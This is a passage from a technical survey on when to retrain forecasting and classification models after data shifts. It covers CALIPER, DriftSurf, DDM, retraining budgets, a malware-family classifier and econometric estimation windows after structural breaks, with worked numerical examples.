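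CALIPER's largest advantage in the study was over incremental updating, but incremental updating had lower error in four of the sixteen pairings of dataset and model. With incremental updating, the small network's error on human movement was 412.6, while every other model stayed below 40. Its updates were probably unstable, since networks that learn one observation at a time are prone to such failures. For the Transformer on the car data, incremental updating had an error of 1.87, against 1.95 to 2.07 for CALIPER in the main comparison (the appendix gives 2.07 with either detector). It was also better on the simulated plant for kernel ridge regression (1.78 against at least 2.04) and decision trees (1.53 against 1.82).

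### Rivals missing from the comparison

The experiments test how long a forecaster should wait for new data if she discards the old model, but not whether she should discard it, because none of the rival methods keeps the old model unchanged or combines it with a new one. For the late-evening bus, the best blend of the old and new models helped from the first day. A forecaster who waits for enough data loses this benefit when she needs it most.

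How much this matters depends on how large the shifts were. If a person in a motion-capture recording switches from one kind of movement to another, the old model may be almost useless, and a blend would soon give it hardly any weight. A chemical plant with a fault still follows much of the same chemistry, so the old model may remain useful. On the chemical plant dataset, incremental updating, which starts from the old model, beat full retraining for two of the four models. The old model's remaining usefulness may explain this, but the study doesn't rule out other explanations.

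The incremental baseline is also weak, since it is plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each observation. Fujiwara and colleagues describe three more elaborate methods for adapting forecasting networks (FSNet, OneNet and PROCEED) but don't test them. Their results show that waiting for enough data is better on average than guessing a sample size, and better than simple incremental updating of a small network. They don't show that it is better than a well-designed method that combines old and new information.

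The test also gives one answer for all models, although flexible models need more observations than simple ones. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge this and present the trigger as a sign that many reasonably flexible models can train stably, not as the best moment to train any particular one.

### Readings from before the alarm

CALIPER's window begins at the alarm, but the shift happened earlier, so the method discards the readings in between along with the old data, even though they come from the new process. Grava and Vrins (2026), in *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM*, show how to recover them. Their detector ranks each new squared error among all the earlier ones and turns the rank into a factor that tends to exceed 1 when the error is unusually large. For every possible starting point, it multiplies the factors from there to the present. It raises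 an alarm when the largest of these products passes a threshold, and that product's starting point is the estimated time of the shift. They then refit the model to all observations since that time and continue with incremental updating.

They tested this on 2,000 simulated observations of a linear relation with five inputs, whose coefficients all changed halfway through. Over 500 runs, the average squared error after the shift was 1.20, compared with 0.62 for a model that restarted at the true moment of the shift and 7.79 for one that restarted from nothing at each ADWIN alarm. Noise alone contributed 0.25.

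The shift in this simulation was so large that, by the crossing-point formula for regressions, a new model would be better than the old one, whose bias was 148, from the seventh observation on. With so short a wait, discarding even a few observations matters. The comparison with ADWIN doesn't isolate the value of those observations, however, because the two methods also differ in how fast they detect the shift. In the first 100 steps after the shift, the ADWIN version's error was 75.6, about half the old model's bias, so much of its loss probably came from late detection. Grava and Vrins also tuned every method on simulated runs with the same pattern of shift, which a forecaster couldn't do. Still, there is no obvious reason CALIPER couldn't start its window at an estimated time of shift, which could shorten the wait considerably when the detector is slow.

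### Ten samples now, a hundred later

The classifier *FARM* adapts to a new malware family after ten samples and retrains after a hundred, which avoids the choice between using an outdated model and waiting a long time. Both numbers are fixed minimum sample sizes, so the system doesn't need to test whether it has enough data.

*FARM* uses a neural network to reduce 1,830 measurements of a program file to 32 numbers. Training pulls programs from the same family together in this 32-dimensional space and pushes different families apart. *FARM* then finds the dense clusters within each known family and records how far each cluster extends from its centre. A new program that lies too far from every centre goes into a buffer. Once ten programs in the buffer form a cluster, *FARM* takes their average position as the centre of a new family. From then on, it assigns each incoming program to the nearest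 centre.

This works with ten samples because the system only has to estimate the new centre from new data. The centre is an average consisting of 32 numbers, while the network has more than four million weights. The old model supplies the space in which the average makes sense. To choose the number ten, the researchers measured how well the system told five new families apart with different numbers of labelled samples from each. Accuracy was 71% with one sample, 80% with five, 81% with ten and 82% with twenty.

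The retraining threshold of 100 samples has a weaker basis. The researchers chose it from experience as a practical minimum, to keep the network from adjusting to a few untypical samples. Once *FARM* reaches it, the network trains on the new programs and all the original data. Unlike CALIPER, *FARM* is right to keep the old data, because a new family doesn't change which programs belong to the existing ones. However, *FARM* collects the 100 samples by its own classification, without an expert's check, so early mistakes can enter the retraining data.

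The gain in F1 score from retraining was very uneven across the eight new families, six of which the table shows.

| New family | After ten samples | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| imali | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| wannacry | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| onlinegames | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| virut | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| hupigon | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| vobfus | 0.61 | 0.99 |

More than half of the total gain came from vobfus. This program often installs malware from two of the families in the original training data, so the old network placed it close to them, and *FARM* recognised only 98 of its 500 samples as new. More samples wouldn't have helped much without changing the network, because it didn't separate vobfus from those two families. Families that the old network already separated, such as imali and wannacry, gained almost nothing from the hundred samples. How much a forecaster gains by waiting therefore depends on whether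 the old model still makes the distinctions that the new process requires.

When the programs in a known family change, *FARM* adds a new centre to that family, which raised the average F1 score from 0.90 to 0.95. It doesn't retrain in these cases, because it usually finds too few changed programs for a reliable update.

### When retraining is scarce and slow

So far a forecaster who retrained too early could retrain again. In practice retraining costs money, and a company may allow only a few runs a year. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of poor predictions. They stress that the forecaster has to decide from a few examples, without knowing the nature or extent of the shift. Their method predicts the model's future performance and accounts for the uncertainty of that prediction. They found that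 it did better than existing techniques in classification tasks on seven datasets.

Waiting is more attractive when retraining is limited. In the late-evening bus example, suppose the forecaster may compute a new average only once in the first 60 forecasts after the metro opens and must then keep it. If she does so after 4 counts, each later forecast has an excess error of 25, the same as with the old average, and the total is 1,500. If she waits for 15 counts, the total is 675. For H forecasts, the best time to compute it is after about √(H · s²/D²) counts, which is 15.5 here. If she may compute the average twice, the best times are after about 10 and 24 counts, for a total of 540. With no limit, the total is 383.

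A delay between training and use, by contrast, hardly changes the best time to train. If the single new average takes eight days to put into service, the best time to compute it moves only from fifteen counts to fourteen, but the total rises from 675 to about 821 because the forecaster uses the old average for longer. Computing the new average earlier would do little to reduce that increase.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) studied retraining budgets and deployment delays together in 3,933 simulated runs. Each stream allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. A new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 steps after the decision to train it, with extra runs at 3 and 2,050 steps, and no other retraining could start during that delay. Some streams were simulated, with 10,000 observations each and a shift in the middle. The others had 50,000 observations each and came from records of network intrusions and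 loan defaults. The shifts were abrupt, gradual or recurring. The model was always a linear classifier. In half of the comparison it stayed frozen between retrainings, and in the other half it also learned from every observation as it arrived.

Dasari compared three rules for using the budget: retraining on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate passed a threshold, or when ADWIN raised an alarm. The table gives the share of correct predictions after the shift, averaged over the three kinds of shift.

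| Policy | Simulated data | Network intrusions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, never retrained | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Frozen, retrained on ADWIN alarms | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Frozen, retrained at an error threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Frozen, retrained on a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Updated after every observation, never retrained | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

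The schedule did best among the frozen models, although it ignores the data. After an abrupt shift in the simulated streams, it reached 70.3%, against 61.8% for the error threshold and 61.4% for ADWIN. The two rules that react to errors did worse because they used their budgets badly. With the shortest delay in the main experiment, the threshold rule used its entire budget on noise before the abrupt or gradual change began. ADWIN rarely raised an alarm during gradual shifts, and under the longest of the three main delays it used only 23% of its budget. The rules that react to errors beat the schedule only when the old and new patterns alternated, and that lead could have been chance.

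None of the three rules checks whether there are enough post-shift data. When retraining is triggered a few steps after the shift, most of the recent observations in the buffer still come from the old process. The schedule has the same problem, but its later runs replace a poor early model with one trained on more of the new data. A rule like CALIPER's might save part of the budget by delaying the first retraining. It would not prevent false alarms before the shift, which were the main cause of the threshold rule's losses.

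With 20 retrainings in a stream of 10,000 observations, the schedule calls for one every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps to come into effect, every second one falls due while the previous one is still under way, so only about ten take place. Yet the longest of the three main delays lowered the schedule's score by less than one percentage point after abrupt and gradual shifts. The threshold rule even improved after abrupt shifts, from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the long delay blocked many of its false alarms and left part of the retraining budget for after the shift.

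The largest differences in the table come from incremental updating rather than the timing of retraining. A linear model that learned from every observation, and was never retrained, was more accurate than any frozen model on all three kinds of data. With these updates, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, which Dasari defined in advance as more than two percentage points together with a clear effect size. Incremental updating failed badly in the CALIPER experiments, but the model there was a small network. A linear classifier with ten inputs has only a few coefficients, which it can relearn quickly and steadily. Dasari cautions that the result may not carry over to deep networks. The models in the study also received every label immediately, so the results don't show how these updates would work for a lender who learns of defaults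 a year late.

In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about schedules. Their rule tracks resource use with a running total that grows with every update and shrinks at a fixed rate over time. It updates the model when the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with this total. The estimate depends on how far the current error is above its lowest past value and how fast the error is rising. With updates allowed in one step out of ten on average, the rule reached 72.8% accuracy on a set of images that changed style in sudden bursts, compared with 65.1% for a fixed schedule. On images of digits that changed more slowly, it led by about two points.

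Several features of the two experiments may explain the disagreement. In *RCCDA* the budget renews, so false alarms before a shift can't exhaust it for good. Updates take effect at once, and each one continues training from the current model for a few steps, so a badly timed update does less damage than a badly timed replacement. The most important difference for a cold start is the supply of data. After a burst, Piaseczny and colleagues give the model a dataset in which images of the new style have already replaced most of the old ones. Their rule determines when to use computing time on plentiful new data, and reacting quickly is much safer there than for a forecaster with only a handful of new observations.

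## Training a new model on trial beside the old one: DriftSurf

DriftSurf, an algorithm for classifying data streams, checks whether a newly trained model predicts better than the old one. After an alarm, it trains a second model and keeps the old one until the second has had lower errors on the same data. CALIPER checks whether there are enough new observations to train on, but it doesn't compare the resulting model with the old one, and neither do the retraining schedules and alarm rules in Dasari's experiments.

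### What a reset costs

The simplest response to an alarm is a reset, in which the forecaster discards the old model and starts again from the observations that follow. Suppose nothing has changed on the late-evening bus, but her detector raises a false alarm on 5% of days. If she resets each time, she has 20 days of counts on average and often far fewer. Her excess error is s² times the average of 1/n, or about 16, which is as bad as ignoring a jump of four passengers forever. With false alarms on 1% of days, the excess error is about 4.7.

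A detector with fewer false alarms usually reacts later, and each day of delay after a jump of 20 passengers adds 400 to the total excess error. Over a year without shifts, the detector with the 1% false alarm rate accumulates about 4,100 less excess error than the one with the 5% rate. If a jump of 20 happens once a year, the 1% detector is therefore better unless it reacts more than ten days later than the other.

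Resetting a model can also be a mistake when the alarm has correctly detected a change. If only the inputs have changed, the old observations are still worth keeping. In *DriftSurf*, Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues (2020) found that even after some changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, a single model could fit the old and new data together. On records of the Australian electricity market, a model that trained on all the data and never reset misclassified 30.2% of price movements, compared with 31.5% for a model that restarted at the presumed date of the shift.

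### DDM and paired learners

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) proposed the drift detection method (DDM), which became a standard way to reset a model. DDM tracks the share p of wrong predictions since the model started, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i) after i predictions. It records p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. When p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts storing observations. At p_min + 3s_min, it discards the old model and trains a new one on the observations since the warning. If the error falls before reaching that level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

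Because p averages over all the model's predictions so far, a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%. By these formulas, the alarm comes after about 100 more predictions if the model has already made 1,000, and after about 310 if it has made 10,000. The new model then starts with roughly 55 observations in the first case and 155 in the second.

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM with three kinds of model on eight artificial streams. On a stream where all the labels reversed, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. It helped a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, much less and made it slightly worse on three streams. On the electricity data, DDM's error for the last day was 10.4%, matching the best of 134 training windows chosen in hindsight. But that day contains only 48 half-hours, and DDM made five mistakes, against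 six for a model trained on the last year and nine for one trained on all the data. The result for the last week is more reliable, with an error of 19.9% for DDM, 19.0% for the best window and 23.5% for all the data.

DDM cannot recover a model once it has discarded it. Bach and Maloof (2008), in *Paired learners for concept drift*, kept a stable model and a short-memory reactive model running side by side at all times, with only the stable one making predictions. According to *LUNAR* (2020), which applies the scheme to another kind of learner, the reactive model takes over when the share of cases in the window that it got right and the stable model got wrong exceeds a threshold. In tests on two artificial problems and three real ones (meeting scheduling, electricity prices and malware), the paired learners did as well as or better than methods that maintain many models. Tahmasbi and colleagues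 object that the scheme is always trying out a second model and offers no control over needless switches while the process is stable. The threshold gives some control, but Bach and Maloof's method has no guarantee.

### How DriftSurf works

DriftSurf receives observations in batches. It predicts the outcomes of each batch, then learns the true labels and trains on them.

1. In a stable period, one model makes all the predictions and trains on every batch. DriftSurf records the model's lowest error on any batch so far.
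2. If the error on a new batch exceeds that record by more than a margin δ, set at 0.1, a trial begins. DriftSurf starts a second model with random weights and trains it only on this batch and later ones. The old model also continues to train.
3. After each batch of the trial, DriftSurf compares the two models' errors on that batch. The better one predicts the next batch.
4. After r batches (four in the experiments), DriftSurf compares the errors on all the batches of the trial together. It keeps the better model and discards the other.
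5. DriftSurf then starts a reserve model, which trains on the batches after the trial but makes no predictions. If the main model's error on any batch exceeds the reserve model's by more than 0.05, another trial begins.

Suppose a mail filter sorts 1,000 messages a day and each evening receives a list of its mistakes. Its error rate is usually 10% and was 8% on its best day, so a rate above 18% starts a trial. The table gives invented error rates for each model on each day's messages. DriftSurf measures these rates after both models have trained on those messages.

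| Day | Old model | New model | Predicts next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: charity appeals flood the inboxes | 19% | 13% | New |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | Old |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | Old |
| 4 | 9% | 12% | Old |
| 21: spammers change their wording | 30% | 22% | New |
| 22 | 29% | 17% | New |
| 23 | 28% | 14% | New |
| 24 | 27% | 13% | New |

Day 1 is a false alarm. The new model has been trained only on the charity appeals, so it handles them well and DriftSurf uses it to predict day 2, when they have stopped. This mistake raises the error by about five percentage points for one day. Over the four days the old model's average error is 12% and the new one's is 13.3%, so DriftSurf keeps the old model and its months of training. A reset would have left the weaker new model in use until it caught up.

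The shift on day 21 is real. The old model gets 30% of that day's predictions wrong, and the new one takes over the next morning. If DriftSurf had waited until the end of the trial to switch, the filter would have misclassified about 400 more messages. The new model wins the trial with an average error of 16.5%, against 28.5% for the old one.

The reserve model matters if the spammers change their wording on day 3, in the middle of the false alarm. The new model then trains on two days of old spam and two of new, so it might win the trial but settle at an error of 17%. DriftSurf would now compare the model's error with that of its own best day, and the error would probably never rise far enough to start another trial. The reserve model, which starts on day 5, trains only on new spam. Once its error falls below 12%, it is more than five points better than the new model, and another trial begins.

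Comparing the models on messages they have just trained on favours the new model, which has trained on little else. The bias is small with 1,000 messages and a few coefficients. But one of the test datasets contains news stories with 47,235 input features, in batches of 202, so a linear classifier has enough coefficients to fit a whole trial perfectly.

*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the 2020 work, removes this bias from the final decision. It freezes a copy of the new model halfway through the trial and tests it on the remaining batches against a copy of the old model frozen before the trial. The new copy must beat the old one by 0.05. *DriftSurf* also drops the reserve model and instead ends a trial as soon as the frozen old model's error is back within the margin. The mail filter's false alarm would therefore end on day 2, and a later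 shift would start a new trial with a clean model. The alarm also uses frozen copies, because a model that trains continuously can partly adapt to a slow change, which makes the change harder to detect.

### The guarantee against an oracle

Tahmasbi and colleagues compare DriftSurf with an oracle called Aware, which knows the date of every shift and restarts from scratch each time. They assume that the estimation error of a model trained on n observations from one process is at most H(n) = h/n^α, with α between 1/2 and 1. This has the same form as Brock and Nagler's bound c/nᵇ. They then measure how far each model's average error on all the data since the last shift lies above the lowest possible average on those data. For Aware, the gap is at most about H(n). For DriftSurf, with high probability and after enough time, it is at most about

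7/4^(1−α) · H(n)

or 3.5 times the oracle's bound if α is 1/2 and 7 times if α is 1. The factor comes from the amount of data behind the model. The proof shows that DriftSurf's model has very probably trained on at least a quarter of the observations since the shift. With a quarter of the data, H is 4^α times as large, and the observations the model hasn't used add at most three quarters as much again.

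The main step in the 2020 analysis is to show that DriftSurf seldom discards a good model. The chance that a false alarm ends in a switch is at most b·exp(−β/r), where β is the old model's age in batches and b is a constant. With r = 4 and a model 20 batches old, the exponential is 0.7%. An older model is therefore less likely to be replaced after a false alarm, whereas a detector that resets on every false alarm always has a young model, even when the process stays the same for a long time.

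The proof also limits the recovery time, which is the time from a shift until the algorithm has a model trained only on post-shift data. With probability 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ it is at most

kr + (2/p)(ln(1/ε₁) + k ln 2)

batches. Here p is the probability that a trial starts on any given batch after the shift, and k is a limit on the number of trials, which depends on ε₂ and on the probability that a trial ends in a switch. If both probabilities are 0.9 and ε₁ and ε₂ are 0.05, the limit is about 21 batches. In practice recovery was much faster: in two of the streams that Tahmasbi and colleagues plotted, it took no longer than one trial of four batches.

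The guarantee barely applies to the cold start, because it begins only after at least twice the limit on the recovery time. With the values above, that is about 43 batches after the shift, but in the experiments with abrupt shifts, the next shift came after 20 to 30 batches. Tahmasbi and colleagues do not estimate the two probabilities, since they depend on how large and frequent the shifts are.

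The 2020 proof also requires abrupt shifts and a convex training error, as in logistic regression but not neural networks. The 2021 proof replaces convexity with the assumption that training reaches the accuracy H(n). It also assumes that the best model in the family makes no errors, which is false for noisy data, and that each shift keeps hurting the old model until DriftSurf replaces it, which is probably false for the electricity data. With the margins that Tahmasbi and colleagues chose, the proof needs batches of more than 320 observations, but four of the ten datasets in the 2020 experiments had batches of 100 to 299.

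### Experiments

The experiments cover ten binary classification datasets: five artificial, three real, and two real with artificial shifts. Variants bring the main comparison to 13 streams. Tahmasbi and colleagues split most of these into 100 batches and used logistic regression throughout. Among the rival methods, MDDM resets the model when its recent error rate, weighted toward the newest results, rises too far above its best level, while AUE maintains ten models and takes a weighted vote. The 2021 version adds a rule that uses DriftSurf's alarm but resets immediately, without a trial, to isolate the value of the trial. The table gives average misclassification rates from that version.

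| Stream | MDDM | Reset on DriftSurf's alarm | AUE | DriftSurf | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 20% wrong labels (SEA) | 28.9% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Artificial, labels reverse (SINE1) | 17.6% | 18.4% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 17.1% |
| Artificial, constant fast change (Hyperplane) | 16.3% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| News stories, labels reverse | 12.5% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
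| Forest types, rotated inputs | 31.1% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 26.7% |
| Flight delays | 34.5% | 33.8% | 33.3% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Electricity prices | 34.4% | 32.0% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Power supply | 32.2% | 30.8% | 30.1% | 29.2% | 30.9% |
| Average of all 13 streams | 23.2% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

Among the four practical methods, DriftSurf had the lowest error on five of the 13 streams, tied for the lowest on three, and was beaten on the other five. MDDM did best when the shift was large and obvious, as when all the labels of SINE1 reversed, because DriftSurf spends at least one batch testing the new model before switching to it. MDDM also did best on the fast Hyperplane stream, which changes continuously, so a new model is out of date by the end of its trial. DriftSurf's advantage came from noisy streams and from streams where a new model was no improvement. On the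 forest data, MDDM raised alarms continually.

DriftSurf did better on average than Aware, which was given the dates of the shifts and restarted at each one. Restarting at the right moment is a poor policy if the old model is still useful or the new one needs several batches to become useful. For the three real datasets, though, Tahmasbi and colleagues had to guess the dates from jumps in the error of a model that never resets.

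The trial itself brings only a modest benefit. DriftSurf's average error was half a percentage point below that of the immediate reset, and most of the gap comes from the electricity, power-supply and noise-free SEA streams. DriftSurf also used more computing time, because a trial trains two models. When every method had the same number of training steps per batch, DriftSurf beat AUE on all 13 streams, but its average error was higher than the reset's, at 22.9% against 22.5%. A trial splits the steps between two models just when the new one needs them most. One advantage of DriftSurf is that its accuracy depends much less on the margin δ, which a forecaster has to set without knowing what shifts will come.

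Letting the better model predict during the trial cut the error on the news stories in the 2020 experiments from 26.3% to 13.6%, but made little difference on most other streams.

### Choosing one model or averaging two

DriftSurf always predicts with one model at a time, so it misses the gain from blending the old and new models' predictions, which is largest when neither model is clearly better. It partly makes up for this by continuing to train the old model on new batches, so that model learns from both old and new data.

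After a large shift, choosing one model works better than averaging several. AUE reduces the weight of its older models but never to zero, and its error on the news stories with reversed labels was 16.7%, against 12.5% for DriftSurf. In the 2020 appendix, Tahmasbi and colleagues also limited AUE to two models and gave it the same computing time as DriftSurf. AUE did worse on 11 of 15 streams and better on three. This second comparison is weak evidence against averaging, because AUE replaces its weaker model after every batch, so a new model gets almost no time to learn unless it immediately outperforms the old one.

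Condor comes closer to blending, training each new model with a penalty for moving away from a weighted average of the earlier ones. With equal computing time, it had lower error than DriftSurf on six of the 15 streams, including power supply (28.2% against 30.5%). On the news stories its error was 34.1%, against DriftSurf's 12.7%, because after the labels reverse, the penalty pulls the new model toward ones trained on the opposite labels.

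Averaging also helps when training is noisy. The main experiments used a training method that reduces the randomness of each update. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead, AUE's ten models beat DriftSurf on eight of the 15 streams. Training noise can cause false alarms in any detector that monitors errors, and a vote of ten models smooths out that noise.

### Later tests

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 15 methods that rely on a model's errors or accuracy, but not DriftSurf, paired learners or the original DDM. They measured AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases. On three artificial streams with abrupt shifts, eleven single detectors combined with decision trees that grow as data arrive averaged between 0.58 and 0.69, so the choice of detector mattered fairly little. The four methods that combine many models scored between 0.72 and 0.94.

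Adaptive random forest, which gives every tree its own detector and trains replacement trees in the background, scored highest. This resembles DriftSurf's approach, applied to one tree at a time, so a false alarm puts only a small part of the forest at risk. On two real streams, however, AUE scored 0.88 and the forest 0.73. Khan and Sadaoui set the window to 50 observations, so the single detectors' low scores may be due as much to the cold start after each reset as to poor detection. They did not count false alarms or measure delays.

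*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2022) included DriftSurf as a baseline in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. DriftSurf did poorly when a shift reached devices at different times. It judged models by their errors averaged over changed and unchanged devices, which made the shift harder to detect. During the transition, some devices also still followed the old pattern while others followed the new one, so no single model could suit them all. The paper's method, FedDrift, starts new models for the affected devices and merges those that turn out to have learned the same pattern. In a later test on images of clothing, *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) found that FedDrift could not settle quickly after a shift because its new models had to be trained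 first.

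## Economic forecasts after a break: how much old data to keep

DriftSurf chooses between two models, whereas economists more often fit one regression and choose which past observations to fit it to. They have few to choose from, since ten years of monthly figures are only 120 observations, and only a handful of those may come after a break (the economists' word for a shift).

The standard practice is to estimate the date of the last break, drop all earlier data and fit the regression to the rest. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that this often gives worse forecasts than a window that starts some time before the break. Including older data helps for the same reason that blending in the old average lowered the error for the late-evening bus. Here the old data are limited too, and the forecaster decides only how far back the window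 goes.

### Three conditions that favour older data

Pesaran and Timmermann split the expected squared error of a forecast into the noise variance and an excess error, which is the sum of a squared bias and an estimation variance. They prove that extending the window further back past the break never reduces the squared bias. It does reduce the estimation variance, unless the old observations were noisier than the new ones. Old data should therefore make up more of the window when the break is small, the noise increased at the break, or the post-break sample is short. If the noise increased, the older observations give a more precise estimate of the relation, and if the coefficients also stayed the same, the forecaster should use all the data.

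The proof assumes that the inputs are independent of the noise at all times. This excludes regressions of a series on its own past values, which are common in economics, so Pesaran and Timmermann studied those by simulation.

Suppose one of the company's bus lines runs to a lake, and its passenger numbers depend on the temperature. To keep to one coefficient, we measure both as differences from their averages, which the forecaster knows. Before the metro opened, each degree above average brought 3 extra passengers. Now it brings 2. The temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the noise variance s² is 100. The old slope's excess error B is the squared change in the slope times the variance of the temperature, which is 25. For a window with m old days and n new ones, N in total, Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for the excess error is

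B · m(m + 2)/(N(N + 2)) + s²/(N − 2)

The formula applies to normally distributed temperatures that are independent from day to day, and to noise that stays the same.

| New days | Error with new days only | Best number of old days | Error with those | Error with 100 old days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3 | 8 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 4 | 11.0 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.4 | 18.3 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 13.6 |

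Five days after the break, the best window contains more old days than new ones, and even a window with 100 old days does better than the new days alone. After forty days, including old data barely helps.

Old data also help more when the break is small and when they are less noisy than the new data. With ten new days, if the slope had changed by only half a passenger, it would be best to keep 64 old days, which would cut the error from 12.5 to 6.1. If the slope had changed by 2 passengers, even one old day would raise the error. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5 before the metro opened and 10 afterwards, five old days would lower the error to 9.2. If the standard deviation had been 20 before and 10 afterwards, one old day would raise the error to 14.7.

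The best window also depends on the inputs on the day of the forecast. If the temperature is average, the old and new slopes give the same forecast, so old data cannot bias it and the forecaster should use all of them. On an unusually hot day, the same break in the slope means that old data can bias the forecast heavily.

### Choosing a window, or averaging over many

To use these results directly, a forecaster has to estimate the break's date, its size and the change in the noise, and then calculate the best window. Pesaran and Timmermann call this the trade-off method. They also propose two methods that don't estimate the break's size.

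In cross-validation, the forecaster holds back the latest part of the sample, for example 25% of it. For each possible starting point, she fits the regression to the data from that point up to the held-back part. She then forecasts the held-back observations one at a time, adding each to the window before forecasting the next, and keeps the starting point with the smallest average squared error. In forecast pooling, she fits the regression to windows of many lengths and averages the forecasts. Both methods work with or without an estimate of the break date.

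Pesaran and Timmermann compared the methods in simulations with 5,000 runs per setting. The table shows a case with 100 observations and a break after the 75th. The series depends on its own previous value and that of another series. The coefficient on the other series rises from 1 to 1.5 (small break) or 2 (large break). The numbers are squared forecast errors relative to those of a regression on all 100 observations.

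| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, true date | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Trade-off method, estimated date | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Cross-validated window, no date | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Average over windows, no date | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The trade-off method implements the theory most directly, but it did slightly worse than using only post-break data, even when given the true break date (0.77 against 0.75 after the small break). Errors in the estimated break size must therefore have cancelled the gain. The possible gain was also small, because 25 observations are plenty for so few coefficients. When the break was small, its date was hard to estimate, and averaging over windows did best among the methods a forecaster could use.

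Cross-validation did badly after the large break partly because every window contained at least ten observations from before the break. With 25 observations held back and a minimum window of ten, no window could start later than the 65th observation. The method is of little use in the first days after a shift because it needs post-break data both to fit the regression and to evaluate it.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, developed the theory of averaging forecasts from estimation windows of different lengths. They proved that when a series has a single break in its mean, the averaged forecast has a smaller bias than the forecast from the longest window, if that window includes data from before the break. Averaging gives the latest observation the most weight, because it is in every window, and gives older observations progressively less.

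The average count on the late-evening bus dropped from 60 to 55. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know when or whether the average changed, and forecasts by averaging the mean counts of the last 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. The table compares her excess error with that of a blend that uses an estimate of the jump, and with that of the best blend, which requires knowing the jump.

| New counts | Average over four windows | Blend with estimated jump | Best blend |
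|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 56 | 20 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5 |

The average over windows is much safer in the first days because its weights do not depend on a noisy estimate. But it reacts to a large jump just as slowly as to a small one. If the bus had lost 20 passengers, the excess error of the average over windows after four days would be 144, compared with 25 for the new average alone.

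Pesaran and Pick found the same division between small and large breaks in simulations with 100 observations. Averaging forecasts over different estimation windows beat using only the data after an estimated break date when the break was at most three quarters of the noise's standard deviation. For a break of one standard deviation, using only the post-break data was better.

They also forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 share indices, with data up to November 2008. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) was 3.2% lower with averaging than with only post-break data, and the improvement was statistically significant for eight of the 20 indices. But using all past data lowered the error by almost as much, 3.0%, and averaging was not significantly better than this for any index. Weekly returns are so noisy that most of the benefit came from not discarding data.

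### Weights for every observation

A window gives each observation either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error. For an average that jumps once, all the old observations have the same weight, and so do all the new ones. Unequal weights among the old observations would add noise without changing the bias, which depends only on their total weight. The weight of a new observation relative to an old one is

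1 + m · D²/s²

where m is the number of old observations and D is the size of the jump. For the bus with 96 old counts and 4 new ones, each new count weighs 25 times as much as an old one. The old counts are so numerous that together they still have 49% of the weight. The excess error is 12.8, close to the 12.5 of the best blend, which assumed an endless history.

In a regression, D becomes the change in the forecast at the current inputs, suitably scaled, and the 1 becomes the ratio of the old noise variance to the new, so observations from a noisier past get less weight.

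With two breaks, the newest data may not have the highest weight. Suppose the bus carried 50 passengers a day for 30 days, then 70 a day for 30 days, then 55 a day for the latest 40 days. Under the formula of Pesaran and colleagues, the weights on a day in each period, from oldest to newest, are in the proportions 91 to 31 to 76. The days at 50 are useful because they offset the bias from the days at 70. These weights are unreliable unless all three levels are known with confidence.

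If the average moves a little every day instead of jumping, the best weights on past data shrink by a constant percentage with each day of age. Shrinking them by 5% a day suits an average whose daily movements are about 5% as large as the noise. For the bus, that means movements of about half a passenger a day.

### Why the size of a recent break is the hard part

The optimal weights are derived for a forecaster who knows both the date and the size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues measured forecast errors when both have to be estimated, in simulations with 100 observations, five of them after the break. The table gives squared errors relative to those of a plain average of all 100 observations, with break sizes in standard deviations of the noise.

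| Method | Break of 0.5 | Break of 1 | Break of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, true date and size | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Optimal weights, both estimated | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Robust weights | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Average over windows | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

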